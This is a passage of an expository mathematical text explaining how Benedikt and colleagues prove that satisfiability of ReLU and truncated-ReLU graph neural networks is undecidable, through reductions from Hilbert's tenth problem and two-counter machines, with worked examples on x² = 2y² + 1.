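The problem remains decidable if we add one readout at the start, even though this makes the numbers unbounded. Suppose the first layer stores at every vertex the number of vertices of each colour, and the component then tests a Presburger formula on these counts. Any natural numbers can occur as the counts, so the network is satisfiable exactly when the formula has a solution in natural numbers. This question is decidable, as it is for linear equations alone. Schwarzentruber notes that it is in NP, because one can guess which side of each "or" holds,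 which leaves a system of linear inequalities in integers.

The missing ingredient is the equation x = y · z. A Presburger formula can express it if one factor has a known bound. For z at most 2, the formula is

> (z = 0 and x = 0) or (z = 1 and x = y) or (z = 2 and x = 2y).

For z at most 1,000, there would be 1,001 cases, which would make the component much wider but no deeper. But one has to write the formula before knowing the solution, and no algorithm can compute, for every equation system, a bound that is guaranteed to contain a solution if one exists. If such an algorithm existed, trying all the values up to the bound would decide Hilbert's tenth problem.

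Computing a product, instead of testing one, runs into a similar limit even when one factor is only 0 or 1. Krishnan and Mossel multiply a number by one of two constants, depending on an input b that is 0 or 1. When the constants are 0 and 1, their formula comes down to

> ReLU(v − M(1 − b)),

which should equal v · b. It does so as long as v is at most M, a constant fixed in the weights. If M is 100, v is 250 and b is 0, the formula gives 150 instead of 0.

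The test works for v of any size, because the formula "(b = 0 and w = 0) or (b = 1 and w = v)" holds exactly when b is 0 or 1 and w = v · b. Each vertex can therefore check a product in which one factor is 0 or 1, but not one in which both factors are unbounded. To check a product of two unbounded factors, Benedikt and colleagues add up checked numbers from many vertices, either over the whole graph or over neighbours only.

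## Multiplication by summing over the whole graph

The first of the two proofs uses the global readout to add up the numbers. It shows that satisfiability is undecidable for ReLU graph neural networks with a readout, even outgoing-only ones (Theorem 6.9 in the extended version of Benedikt and colleagues' paper). The network in the proof has 15 layers regardless of how many equations it encodes, and only two of those layers add up numbers from different vertices.

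### Two sums make a product

A small example in the paper shows how repeated sums can multiply. The network has three layers, one colour and a fixed natural number a. Suppose that the input graph has N vertices and that k of them have the colour. The first layer uses the readout to give every vertex the number k. The second layer uses it again, and this time the sum has N terms that all equal k, so the total is N · k. The second layer compares this total with a by computing

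> s = ReLU(N · k − a) and t = ReLU(a − N · k),

and the third layer returns ReLU(1 − s − t). The result is 1 if N · k = a, and 0 otherwise. For a = 6, four graphs give these numbers:

| Vertices N | Coloured vertices k | Second sum N · k | s | t | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One factor is the size of each term and the other is the number of terms, which a feedforward network cannot vary.

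This network is satisfiable for every a. For a at least 1, we can use a graph with a vertices, one of them coloured. For a = 0, we can use a single uncoloured vertex. If we add a test that at least two vertices have the colour, then k is at least 2, and so is N, because N is at least k. The network is then satisfiable exactly when a is composite.

### Why the activation must not be capped

The number k passes through an activation function between the first sum and the second. ReLU leaves k unchanged, but truncated ReLU would turn every positive k into 1, so the second sum would be N whether the graph had one coloured vertex or a thousand. Scaling k down first would only raise the count at which this happens. If the first layer divided k by 100, counts up to 100 would remain distinct, but 101 and 102 would both become 1.

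A capped network can still compare two large sums within one layer, before the cap applies. A different undecidability proof relies on this for networks that sum over both incoming and outgoing neighbours. For outgoing-only networks with a readout, however, the cap can determine whether satisfiability is decidable. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) shows that it is decidable for such networks with truncated ReLU and integer weights. The network of Theorem 6.9 is also outgoing-only and has integer weights, but it uses ordinary ReLU.

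### Storing numbers and products in a graph

In the small example, one factor is always the number of all vertices. A system of equations may contain the product of any two variables, so the general construction gives each variable its own colour. The value of a variable is the number of vertices with its colour. A vertex may have several colours, and only the number of vertices of each colour matters. A single readout gives every vertex the values of all the variables, and the linear equations then need only the threshold tests.

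The product y · z equals a sum over all vertices in which each vertex with colour z contributes y and every other vertex contributes 0. Each vertex has y from the readout and a feature b that is 1 if the vertex has colour z and 0 if not, so its contribution is y · b. But ReLU layers can compute y · b only for y up to a bound fixed by their weights.

Checking a proposed value of y · b works for every y, so Benedikt and colleagues let the input graph supply the proposed value as a number of out-neighbours. For each product equation x = y · z they add two helper colours, which we can call "hub" and "leaf". The network checks that

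- every hub has exactly y leaves among its out-neighbours, and every other vertex has none,
- the graph has exactly z hubs, and
- the leaf counts at all the vertices add up to x.

If z hubs have y leaves each, the leaf counts add up to y · z, so x must equal y · z. The construction uses edges only for this.

The network has a hub colour and a leaf colour for every equation, including the linear ones, which do not use them. A system with n variables and m equations therefore gives a network with n + 2m colours.

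### The fifteen layers

For a given product equation, let H(u) be 1 if vertex u is a hub and 0 if not, and let L(u) be the number of leaves among the out-neighbours of u.

| Layers | What they compute at each vertex u |
|---|---|
| 1 | the value of every variable, by readout; L(u) for every product, by summing over out-neighbours; a copy of H(u) for every product; the constant 1 |
| 2 to 9 | a feature c(u), which is 1 if L(u) and H(u) fit together for every product, and 0 if not |
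| 10 | the sums of L, H, c and the constant 1 over the whole graph |
| 11 to 14 | a feature that is 1 if these sums and the values of the variables meet all the remaining conditions, and 0 if not |
| 15 | a copy of that result as the first feature, which decides acceptance |

All the features in layers 1 and 10 are sums or copies of natural numbers, so ReLU does not change them. Layers 2 to 9 and 11 to 14 are tests for Presburger formulas.

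The formula tested in layers 2 to 9 contains, for each product x = y · z, the condition

> (L(u) = 0 and H(u) = 0) or (L(u) = y and H(u) = 1).

Layer 1 delivers y to the vertex as a feature, so the condition is a linear comparison between features and contains no multiplication. Each equality is a pair of inequalities, so the formula has four levels: inequalities, "and" within each bracket, "or" between the brackets, and a final "and" over all the products. Each level takes two layers, so the test takes eight.

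Layers 11 to 14 test three kinds of condition, again joined by "and". The values of the variables must satisfy every equation of the form x = 1 or x = y + z. For each product x = y · z, the sum of L must equal x and the sum of H must equal z. Finally, the sum of c must equal the sum of the constant 1. This formula has two levels, the inequalities and the single "and" that joins them, so it takes four layers.

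The network is outgoing-only because only layer 1 sums over neighbours, and it uses only the edges that leave a vertex.

### How one comparison covers every vertex

Satisfiability requires only one accepted vertex, but the condition on hubs and leaves must hold at every vertex. The last comparison in layers 11 to 14 ensures this. Summing the constant 1 over the graph gives the number of vertices. Since c(u) is 1 when vertex u meets the condition and 0 otherwise, summing c gives the number of vertices that meet it. The two sums are equal exactly when every vertex meets the condition.

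Failures at different vertices cannot cancel in this sum, because c(u) is always 0 or 1. *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (Sälzer, 2026) avoids cancellation differently, for networks without a readout on graphs of bounded degree. There, each vertex carries an error that is 0 if its conditions hold and positive otherwise. The network sums these errors along the edges to the vertex that decides acceptance. Since no error is negative, the total is 0 only if every error is 0.

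### From an accepted graph to a solution

The reduction is correct if the network is satisfiable exactly when the equation system has a solution. Suppose first that the network accepts some vertex of some graph, which may have any structure. We set each variable to the number of vertices with its colour and must show that these values solve the system.

Since the network accepts, all the conditions in layers 11 to 14 hold. The equations of the form x = 1 and x = y + z are among them. The comparison of the two sums also holds, so every vertex meets the condition on hubs and leaves. For a product x = y · z, this means that at every vertex u either L(u) and H(u) are both 0, or L(u) = y and H(u) = 1. In both cases

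> L(u) = y · H(u).

Summing this equation over all vertices shows that the sum of L is y times the sum of H, because y is the same at every vertex. Layers 11 to 14 have checked that the sum of L is x and the sum of H is z. Therefore x = y · z, and the numbers solve the whole system.

Different hubs may have edges to the same leaf. That leaf then counts once at each hub, and the sums are still correct.

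### From a solution to an accepted graph

Suppose now that the system has a solution. Let M be its largest value, or 1 if all the values are 0, since a graph must have at least one vertex. Benedikt and colleagues build a graph with M vertices v₁, …, v_M in a first group and M² vertices in a second group, where M vertices v(j, 1), …, v(j, M) belong to each vⱼ. The only edges run from each vⱼ to each of its own M vertices.

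If a variable has value a, the vertices v₁, …, vₐ have its colour. For a product x = y · z, the hubs are v₁, …, v_z, and the leaves are the first y vertices that belong to each hub. The helper colours of linear equations stay unused.

In this graph every hub has exactly y leaves among its out-neighbours. The other vertices of the first group have none, because the vertices that belong to them are not leaves, and the vertices of the second group have no out-neighbours. So c(u) is 1 everywhere and the sum of c equals the number of vertices. The sum of H is z and the sum of L is z · y. Since the values solve the system, z · y = x and the linear equations hold. The network therefore accepts v₁.

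The same network works if all edges are undirected. Each leaf then gains a neighbour in the first group, but no vertex of that group is a leaf, so the leaf counts do not change. The argument for the converse does not use edge directions.

A computer can compute the network's weights from the equations, so the translation is a reduction, and satisfiability is undecidable for these networks. The number of layers is the same whatever the equations are, so satisfiability remains undecidable under any depth limit of 15 or more layers.

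Satisfiability remains undecidable if we also limit the size of the network, even for a single family of networks that differ only in two biases. A universal equation has a parameter a that encodes a program and its input. We can give a its own colour instead of building the number from simple equations. Layers 11 to 14 then test whether exactly a vertices have that colour. This test is a pair of inequalities with the constant a, so a appears only in two biases of layer 11. All the other weights, the number of features and the number of colours are the same for every program.

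### The example x² = 2y² + 1

The system for x² = 2y² + 1 with y at least 1 has 12 variables and 11 equations, so its network has 12 + 22 = 34 colours. Only two of the equations are products, p = x · x′ and q = y · y′, so 18 of the 22 helper colours are unused.

The solution x = 3, y = 2 makes p = 9 the largest value. The graph built from it has 90 vertices, 9 in the first group and 81 in the second, and 81 edges. All nine vertices v₁, …, v₉ have colour p, since p = 9. The first eight have colour r, the first three have colours x and x′, the first two have y and y′, and so on. No vertex has colour z, since z = 0.

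For p = x · x′ with x = x′ = 3, the graph has x′ hubs (v₁, v₂ and v₃), and each hub has x leaves.

| Vertices | How many | H(u) | L(u) | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | 3 | 1 | 3 | yes, since x = 3 |
| v₄ to v₉ | 6 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| second group | 81 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Sum over the graph | 90 | 3 | 9 | at 90 vertices |

Layers 11 to 14 then compare the sum of L with p and the sum of H with x′. Both pairs match, with values 9 and 3. For q = y · y′, the hubs are v₁ and v₂, with two leaves each. The leaf sum is 4 and the hub sum is 2, which match q = 4 and y′ = 2. The nine linear equations also hold, and the network accepts.

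Suppose we move one edge of this graph so that the third leaf of v₃ becomes an out-neighbour of v₂ instead. The unchanged colours still encode a correct solution, and the sums of L and H are still 9 and 3. But v₂ now has four leaves and v₃ has two, so both fail the condition. The sum of c drops to 88, below the required 90, so the network rejects every vertex. The reduction still works, because it only needs at least one accepted graph for each solvable system.

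The same comparison prevents the network from accepting false solutions. For example, x = 7 and y = 5 are not a solution, since 7² = 49 but 2 · 5² + 1 = 51. Suppose we try to hide the difference by setting p to 51, so that all nine linear equations hold, and colouring a graph with 51 + 51² = 2,652 vertices accordingly. The equation p = x · x′ then requires both seven hubs with seven leaves each and a leaf sum of 51. We can reach 51 by giving six hubs seven leaves each and the last hub nine. Every sum then has the correct value except the number of vertices that meet the condition, which is 2,651 instead of 2,652. If the network did not compare these two numbers, it would accept 7² = 51.

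### How large the accepted graphs are

The graph with 90 vertices is easy to describe, but nine vertices are enough because hubs can share leaves. The vertices v₁, …, v₉ are coloured with the variables as before. The leaves for p = x · x′ are v₇, v₈ and v₉, and each of v₁, v₂ and v₃ has an edge to all three. The leaves for q = y · y′ are v₅ and v₆, and each of v₁ and v₂ has an edge to both. With these 13 edges, every hub has the right number of leaves, the leaf counts again add up to 9 and 4, and the network accepts.

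The smallest solution with y at least 1 has x = 3, which requires nine vertices of colour p, so no graph with fewer than nine vertices can work. A search through all graphs in order of size would therefore succeed at nine vertices, but with 34 colours there are 2³⁸⁷, or about 3 × 10¹¹⁶, graphs of that size.

In general, an accepted graph has at least as many vertices as the largest value in the solution it encodes. A small change in the equations can make this value very large. For example, replacing the coefficient 2 with 61 adds only about a dozen equations, but the smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with y at least 1 is x = 1,766,319,049, y = 226,153,980. The variable p for x² is about 3.1 × 10¹⁸, so the network accepts no graph with fewer vertices than that.

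When the parameter *a* changes, only two biases change in the networks built from a universal equation. Yet the size of the smallest accepted graph, where one exists, grows faster than any computable function of *a*.

### A shorter version for teaching

In his lecture notes, Schwarzentruber gives a version of this proof that takes less than a page. He also stores the value of a variable as a number of marked vertices and reads it with a global sum. For each equation x = y · z, he adds two features, which play the roles of L and H, and imposes the same three conditions. At each vertex, either both features are 0, or the first is y and the second is 1. Over the whole graph, the first feature must sum to x and the second to z.

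This is the main idea of the argument, but the short version omits the proof that the reduction is correct and two parts of the full construction. One is the origin of the feature L, which must be able to equal any y and so cannot be a colour. Benedikt and colleagues obtain L by counting leaves.

The other is the requirement that the condition hold at all vertices. Schwarzentruber mentions "each vertex" in his explanation, and earlier in his notes he defines an operator for "all vertices" by comparing two global counts, as layers 11 to 14 do. But his formula for products does not contain that operator, and read literally it tests only the vertex that the network is about to accept.

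For example, let y and z both be 2. Suppose L = 2 and H = 1 at the vertex in question, L = 5 and H = 1 at a second vertex, and both features are 0 everywhere else. The first vertex meets the condition, and the sum of H is 2, as it should be, but the sum of L is 7. Without a check at the second vertex, the network would accept 7 as the product of 2 and 2.

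## Multiplication by summing over neighbours only

The second proof does not use the global readout. Benedikt and colleagues show in Theorem 6.10 that satisfiability is undecidable even for local ReLU networks, in which a vertex receives numbers only from its neighbours, as long as the sums run over both outgoing and incoming edges. The proof uses the same threshold tests, hubs and leaves as before, but it needs a new way to compute at each hub how many leaves that hub should have.

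### Values that belong to one vertex

In the global construction, a readout gives every vertex the values of all the variables. A local network cannot do this, because its output at a vertex depends only on the part of the graph within a fixed number of steps of that vertex. For example, adding an isolated coloured vertex to a graph changes the readout at every vertex, but does not change the features that a local network computes at the old vertices.

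Benedikt and colleagues therefore define the values relative to a single vertex, the centre. The value of a variable is the number of the centre's out-neighbours that have the variable's colour, and one layer of local aggregation computes all these numbers. The layer also counts every other vertex's out-neighbours by colour. The network treats each vertex as a possible centre and accepts it if the counts there solve the equation system.

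The centre can test the linear equations using only its own counts. For a product x = y · z, the hubs are out-neighbours of the centre, and each hub must have exactly y leaves among its own out-neighbours. The hub must test this condition, but y is a count at the centre.

### Sending the count back

A small network with four layers and one colour shows how the count reaches the neighbours. In this example, the centre has three out-neighbours, two of them coloured, and the graph has no other vertices or edges.

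| Layer | What it computes at each vertex | At the centre | At each out-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sum of the colour over out-neighbours | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | sum of layer 1 over in-neighbours | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | sum of layer 2 over out-neighbours, compared with a fixed number a | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 if the two numbers are equal, 0 otherwise | 1 if a = 6 | 1 if a = 0 |

In general, if the centre has d out-neighbours and k of them are coloured, the sum in layer 3 is d · k. Here d takes the place of the total number of vertices in the example with a readout.

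The method fails if one of the three out-neighbours has a second incoming edge. Suppose this edge comes from a vertex b with five coloured out-neighbours. The shared out-neighbour then receives 2 + 5 = 7 instead of 2, and the centre's sum is 2 + 2 + 7 = 11. With a = 11, the network would accept the centre, although 3 · 2 = 6.

A local network can detect such edges by summing the constant 1 over in-neighbours, which counts them. If an out-neighbour u of the centre has exactly one in-neighbour, that in-neighbour is the centre. The sum over u's in-neighbours then has only one term, so the count that u receives is the centre's own.

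The count also has to pass through the activation function, which again requires ReLU without a cap. Benedikt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a vertex that has edges to two others, one with edges to green vertices and the other with edges to blue vertices. A local ReLU network can test whether the two groups are equally large, because two layers carry both counts to the first vertex. Schwarzentruber writes out a similar network that tests whether there are at least as many red vertices as blue ones two steps away. But for any local network with truncated ReLU, there is a number N such that the first vertex gets the same features whenever both groups have at least N members. The network therefore cannot distinguish N green and N blue vertices from N green and N + 1 blue ones.

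### The sixteen layers

The full network has one more layer than the global one, to return the counts. As before, H(u) marks the hubs, L(u) counts the leaves among the out-neighbours of u, and c(u) records whether u meets its conditions.

| Layers | What they compute | Difference from the global network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the count of every variable, L(u), H(u) and the constant 1 | the counts cover only out-neighbours |
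| 2 | the sums of the variable counts and of the constant 1 over in-neighbours | new |
| 3 to 10 | c(u) | uses the received counts and also requires exactly one in-neighbour |
| 11 | the sums of L, H, c and the constant 1 | over out-neighbours instead of the whole graph |
| 12 to 15 | the linear equations and the comparisons of the sums | none |
| 16 | a copy of the result as the first feature | none |

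Every vertex now carries two versions of each variable, its own count and the count it receives. The centre needs the first for the linear equations, and a hub needs the second for the condition

> (L(u) = 0 and H(u) = 0) or (L(u) = received y and H(u) = 1).

The system that expresses x² = 2y² + 1 has 12 variables and 11 equations, which makes 48 features in layer 2. The final "and" includes the requirement of exactly one in-neighbour along with the other conditions, so the formula still has four levels and takes eight layers.

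The network now compares the sum of c with the sum of the constant 1 over only the centre's out-neighbours, which is enough for the proof. Suppose the network accepts a vertex v in some graph, and let the counts at v be the values of the variables. Then every out-neighbour u of v has v as its only in-neighbour and receives the true value of y, so L(u) = y · H(u). The rest of the argument is the same as for the global network, with sums over the out-neighbours of v instead of the whole graph.

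Only layers 1, 2 and 11 add up numbers from other vertices, so acceptance depends only on vertices within three steps of the centre, however many equations the system has. The rest of the graph may have any structure. The region within three steps can still have any size, because a vertex can have any number of neighbours. If no vertex could have more than 100 neighbours, there would be only finitely many such regions, and one could try them all.

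As in the global construction, a universal equation gives a single family of networks that differ in only two biases, which are now in layer 12.

### What a second incoming edge would allow

The check for a single in-neighbour is essential to the reduction. In the earlier false solution x = 7, y = 5 with p = 51, six hubs for p = x · x′ have seven leaves each and the last has nine. The global network rejects this solution because of the last hub.

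In the local network, we can change the number that the last hub receives by adding a vertex b with edges to this hub and to two new vertices of colour x, which are not out-neighbours of the centre. The count for x at b is 2, so the hub receives 7 + 2 = 9, which matches its nine leaves. Without the check on in-neighbours, the network would accept the false equation 7² = 51.

For this system the mistake would not change the answer, since x² = 2y² + 1 has integer solutions such as x = 3, y = 2. It would for x² = 2y² with y at least 1, which has no integer solution. With x = 7 and y = 5, the linear equations of that system require p = 50. We give the last hub eight leaves and give b a single out-neighbour of colour x. The hub then receives 7 + 1 = 8 and every other condition holds, so without the check the network would be satisfiable even though the equations have no solution. The check prevents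 this because the last hub has two in-neighbours, so its value of c is 0 and the centre's two sums differ by 1.

### The tree for x² = 2y² + 1

For the converse, we need an accepted graph for every solvable system. Given a solution whose largest value is M, Benedikt and colleagues use a tree with (M + 1)² vertices whose edges all lead away from the root. The root v₀ is the centre. It has M out-neighbours that carry the colours of the variables, which we call value vertices, and M further out-neighbours v₁, …, v_M, which can serve as hubs. Each of v₁, …, v_M has M out-neighbours of its own, which can serve as leaves.

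In the solution x = 3, y = 2, the largest value is p = 9, so the tree has 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 vertices and 99 edges. The hubs and leaves are the same as in the global example, and the nine value vertices have the variable colours that v₁ to v₉ had there.

After layer 1, the root has the counts p = 9, x = 3 and x′ = 3. Layer 2 sends them to its 18 out-neighbours, where layers 3 to 10 test the conditions:

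| Out-neighbours of the root | How many | In-neighbours of each | Received x | H(u) | L(u) | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| v₄ to v₉ | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| value vertices | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Sum at the root | 18 | | | 3 | 9 | at 18 vertices |

The sum of L matches p = 9, the sum of H matches x′ = 3, and all 18 out-neighbours meet their conditions. The conditions for q = y · y′ and the linear equations hold as in the global example, so the network accepts the root.

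The root has no in-neighbour and would fail the check, but the check applies only to the centre's out-neighbours, which do not include the root. The root is the only vertex that the network accepts, because no other vertex has an out-neighbour with the colour of a variable. At every other vertex, all the counts are therefore 0 and the equation u = 1 fails. The global network's final test uses the same numbers at every vertex, so it accepts either all vertices of a graph or none.

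A much smaller graph also works, because leaves may have several incoming edges. The first three value vertices can serve as hubs that share three leaves for p, and the first two can also share two leaves for q. With the centre and the nine value vertices, this makes 15 vertices. The global network accepted a graph with only nine vertices, in which some of the vertices that carried the values were also leaves. That saving is impossible here, because a leaf that was also an out-neighbour of the centre would have incoming edges from both the centre and a hub.

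### Undirected graphs

GNNs usually work on undirected graphs, where each layer computes a single sum over all neighbours and cannot separate incoming from outgoing edges. In the undirected version of the tree, v₁ is adjacent to the root and to the nine vertices below it, so it has ten neighbours. Requiring exactly one neighbour would exclude every hub that has leaves.

The appendix to Benedikt and colleagues' paper solves this by requiring each vertex u next to the centre to have exactly one neighbour at which the count of at least one variable is positive. The network also checks that the centre's own counts are not all 0, so the centre must be that neighbour. Vertex u may have many other neighbours, but all their counts are 0 and add nothing to the sum that u receives. The proof then continues as for directed graphs, showing that satisfiability is undecidable for local ReLU networks on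 undirected graphs (Theorem A.14).

The network needs 20 layers instead of 16, because every vertex has to find out whether it has a positive count before it can tell its neighbours. This is an "or" of inequalities, a formula of depth 2, which takes the four layers from 2 to 5. Layer 6 then sends back both the counts and the results of this test. (As printed, the formula covers as many variables as there are equations, but the proof uses it for all the variables.)

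The 100-vertex tree with undirected edges passes the new check. The root has positive counts, but the vertices below v₁ have counts of 0 because their only neighbour, v₁, has no variable colour. Each of the root's 18 neighbours therefore has exactly one neighbour with a positive count.

This works because the tree keeps value vertices and hubs separate. In the directed case we could combine them to save space, but in the undirected version of the 15-vertex graph, the leaves would be adjacent to vertices with variable colours and so would have positive counts. Each hub would then have several neighbours with positive counts and fail the check. With three separate hubs, which again share their leaves, an undirected graph with 18 vertices is enough.

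A solution in which every variable is 0 would leave the centre without a positive count, so the appendix proves the equivalence only for solutions with at least one non-zero value. This does not weaken the result, because we can add the equation u = 1, with u a new variable, to any system. The new equation excludes the all-zero solution and does not affect whether the system is solvable.

Schwarzentruber also states the theorem for undirected graphs and gives a one-sentence proof, in which a local operator around the root simulates the operator for "all vertices". The local operator corresponds to comparing the number of the centre's neighbours with the number that meet their conditions. The proof does not explain how the neighbours receive the centre's values or how counts from elsewhere are kept out of their sums. The extra layers in the appendix are needed for these two steps.

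### Why the sums over incoming edges are needed

On directed graphs, an outgoing-only local network has no counterpart to layer 2. Benedikt and colleagues point out that in such a network an edge from a parent to a child does not affect the child's features. A hub with three leaves therefore has the same features whether y is 3 or 300 at the centre. The centre can still add up the leaf counts of its hubs, but the total does not determine the individual counts. Three hubs with three leaves each give 9, while hubs with three, three and four leaves give 10, and the network could not reject 10 as the product of 3 and 3.

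Giving every hub an edge back to the centre, so that the hub can read y along it, does not repair this, because the network cannot check where the edge leads. The hub with four leaves could have an edge to some other vertex, at which the count for y is 4, and it would pass the test. When the network can sum over incoming edges, the edge that makes a vertex an out-neighbour of the centre also carries the centre's count back to that vertex, so both steps involve the same centre. The same holds for an undirected edge. In an outgoing-only network on directed graphs, the two steps need two separate edges, and the features are the same whether the second edge returns to the centre or leads to an identical copy of it.

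No encoding of Hilbert's tenth problem can work for local ReLU networks that sum only over out-neighbours on directed graphs, because satisfiability is decidable there. Schwarzentruber lists the problem as decidable when the search covers all directed graphs, but undecidable when it covers only undirected ones. Restricting the search to undirected graphs makes the problem harder because it guarantees that every edge has a reverse edge, which these networks cannot check.

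## Two variants: capped activations and acceptance at every vertex

Both ReLU proofs need features that can hold counts of any size. Truncated ReLU doesn't allow this, but Benedikt and colleagues show that satisfiability is still undecidable for truncated ReLU networks with a global readout and sums over both outgoing and incoming edges (Theorem 4.19). They also prove that a stricter question is undecidable, namely whether a network accepts every vertex of some graph.

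### What a capped network can compare

The truncated ReLU, cap(s), is 0 when s is negative, 1 when s is above 1, and s in between. If all weights and biases are integers, every feature in every layer is 0 or 1. Fractional weights allow more values, but only finitely many for a given network, no matter how large the graph is.

Large numbers can still occur inside the brackets. Suppose a vertex has e green out-neighbours and the whole graph has z blue vertices. One layer can compute

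> p = cap(e − z + 1) and q = cap(z − e + 1).

The results p and q are both 1 exactly when e = z, whatever the size of the numbers. For example, if e = 4 and z = 3, then p = cap(2) = 1 and q = cap(0) = 0. Later layers receive only the outcome of the comparison, not e and z themselves.

Benedikt and colleagues first write their conditions in a logic built from such comparisons. They call it MP², for "two-variable modal logic with Presburger quantifiers". An MP² formula holds or fails at each vertex. The simplest formulas name a colour, and one can combine formulas with "not", "and" and linear inequalities between counts, such as

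> #out[φ] − #all[ψ] ≥ 0.

Here #out[φ] and #in[φ] are the numbers of out-neighbours and in-neighbours where the formula φ holds, and #all[φ] is the number of vertices in the whole graph where φ holds. We can express that φ holds at every vertex by requiring #all[φ] to equal the total number of vertices.

A truncated ReLU network can evaluate any MP² formula, starting with its smallest parts (Theorem 4.12). Each part takes one layer:

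| Formula | Feature that encodes it |
|---|---|
| not p | cap(1 − p) |
| p and q | cap(p + q − 1) |
| a·#out[p] + b·#all[q] ≥ d | cap(a · [sum of p over out-neighbours] + b · [sum of q over all vertices] − d + 1) |

The last row is correct because a, b, d and the counts are whole numbers. If the inequality holds, the number in the brackets is at least 1, and otherwise it is at most 0. The same threshold test takes two layers with ordinary ReLU.

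One can also translate truncated ReLU networks into MP² formulas, because each feature has only finitely many possible values and one can write a formula for each value. MP² and truncated ReLU networks can therefore express the same properties of vertices.

### Multiplication by matching vertices

As in the earlier global proof, the number of vertices of a given kind represents the value of a variable. But a capped network cannot pass a hub's leaf count to a later layer, so the new proof represents each unit of the product by a separate vertex.

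For an equation x = y · z, let X, Y and Z be the sets of vertices that represent the three values. The formula requires that

- every vertex in Y has exactly as many out-neighbours in X as there are vertices in Z, and
- every vertex in X has exactly one in-neighbour in Y.

The first condition implies that y · z edges lead from Y to X, and the second implies that there are x such edges, so x = y · z.

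Schwarzentruber draws the case 6 = 2 · 3. Y has two vertices and X has six. The first vertex of Y has edges to three vertices of X, and the second has edges to the other three. The three vertices of Z need no edges, because only their number matters. A seventh vertex in X would either have no incoming edge from Y or give some vertex of Y a fourth outgoing edge. If X had only five vertices, at least two of the six edges from Y would end at the same vertex.

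For x = y + z, the edges form a one-to-one matching. Every vertex in Y or Z has exactly one out-neighbour in X, and every vertex in X has exactly one in-neighbour in Y or Z. An MP² formula can compare #all[X] with #all[Y] + #all[Z] directly, so the edges are not strictly necessary for addition, but they are for multiplication.

A variable usually occurs in several equations, and the edges for one equation could interfere with those for another. Benedikt and colleagues avoid this by giving every equation its own copy of every variable. Each vertex has at most one colour for an equation and at most one for a variable, and the formula requires all copies of a variable to have the same size. A system with n variables and m equations then needs n + m colours.

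The copies make the graphs larger. In the running example x² = 2y² + 1 with y at least 1, the 12 values for x = 3, y = 2 add up to 38. With 11 equations, the graph needs 11 · 38 = 418 vertices, and 42 edges are enough. No smaller graph works, because every other solution with y at least 1 has larger values. For the same system, the ReLU network with a readout accepts a graph with nine vertices.

### Where the matching comes from

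Bednarczyk, Orłowska and colleagues had already multiplied numbers this way in *On Classical Decidable Logics extended with Percentage Quantifiers and Arithmetics* (2021). They too start from simple equation systems, link each element of Y to as many elements of X as there are elements in Z, and allow each element of X only one predecessor.

Their logic extends two-variable first-order logic with statements such as "exactly 50% of all elements have this property", but it cannot compare two counts directly. To express that two sets R and J are equally large, they mark half of all elements and place R in the marked half and J in the unmarked half. They then require that J and the marked elements outside R together make up exactly half of all elements. For example, if 10 of 20 elements are marked and R has 3, there are 7 + |J| such elements, so J must also have 3.

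Bednarczyk and colleagues use a separate relation for each product, so they do not need copies of the variables. The input graph of a GNN, however, has only one kind of edge.

### Why the network needs incoming edges

Without sums over incoming edges, a network could not check the second condition on products. Both vertices of Y could have edges to the same three vertices of X, and X could contain any number of other vertices with no edges from Y. This encoding therefore does not settle the outgoing-only case. Benedikt and colleagues left that case open, and *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* later proved it decidable for integer weights.

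On undirected graphs, a single sum over all neighbours is enough, because every edge between X and Y contributes to the sum at both of its ends. Schwarzentruber proves undecidability for truncated ReLU networks with a readout in this form.

The theorem also covers ordinary ReLU networks with a readout and both kinds of neighbour sum, since cap(s) = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). It does not replace the two ReLU proofs, because one works without incoming edges and the other without a readout.

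### Acceptance at every vertex

A network is universally satisfiable if there is a finite graph in which it accepts every vertex. Such a network is also satisfiable, but some satisfiable networks are not universally satisfiable. Suppose a network accepts a vertex exactly when it is green and has an out-neighbour that is not green. A two-vertex graph with an edge from a green vertex to a non-green one satisfies it. But if the network accepted every vertex of some graph, all the vertices would be green, so none could have the non-green out-neighbour that acceptance requires.

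With a readout, satisfiability and universal satisfiability reduce to each other. Extra layers can count the accepted vertices and compute at every vertex whether there is at least one, which reduces satisfiability to universal satisfiability. For the other direction, they compute at every vertex whether the count equals the number of vertices in the graph.

The outgoing-only ReLU network from the global proof does not need these extra layers, because it accepts either every vertex of a graph or none. Universal satisfiability is therefore undecidable for outgoing-only ReLU networks with a readout (Theorem 6.15). The matching formula also has the same truth value at every vertex, so universal satisfiability is also undecidable for truncated ReLU networks with a readout and both kinds of neighbour sum (Theorem 4.20).

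The network from the local proof, by contrast, cannot accept every vertex of a graph that encodes a value above 1. It requires every out-neighbour of an accepted vertex to have exactly one in-neighbour. If it accepted all N vertices, each would have at most one incoming edge, so the graph would have at most N edges. But an equation such as u = 1 requires every vertex to have at least one outgoing edge, so each would have exactly one outgoing edge and no variable could exceed 1.

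### Two-counter machines

For local ReLU networks, Benedikt and colleagues instead reduce from the halting problem for two-counter machines. Such a machine has two counters, c₀ and c₁, which hold natural numbers and start at 0. Its program is a numbered list of instructions, each of which has one of three forms:

- Add 1 to a counter and continue with the next instruction.
- If a counter is 0, jump to a given instruction. Otherwise subtract 1 from it and continue with the next instruction.
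- Halt.

Marvin Minsky proved that no algorithm can decide whether a given two-counter machine halts. Two counters are enough because one can hold an ordinary program's whole memory, encoded as a single number, while the other serves as working space.

An example program has four instructions. The first two each add 1 to c₀. The third jumps back to instruction 1 if c₀ is 0 and otherwise subtracts 1, and the fourth halts. The machine executes each instruction once, and c₀ takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 1.

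### A run as a path of vertices

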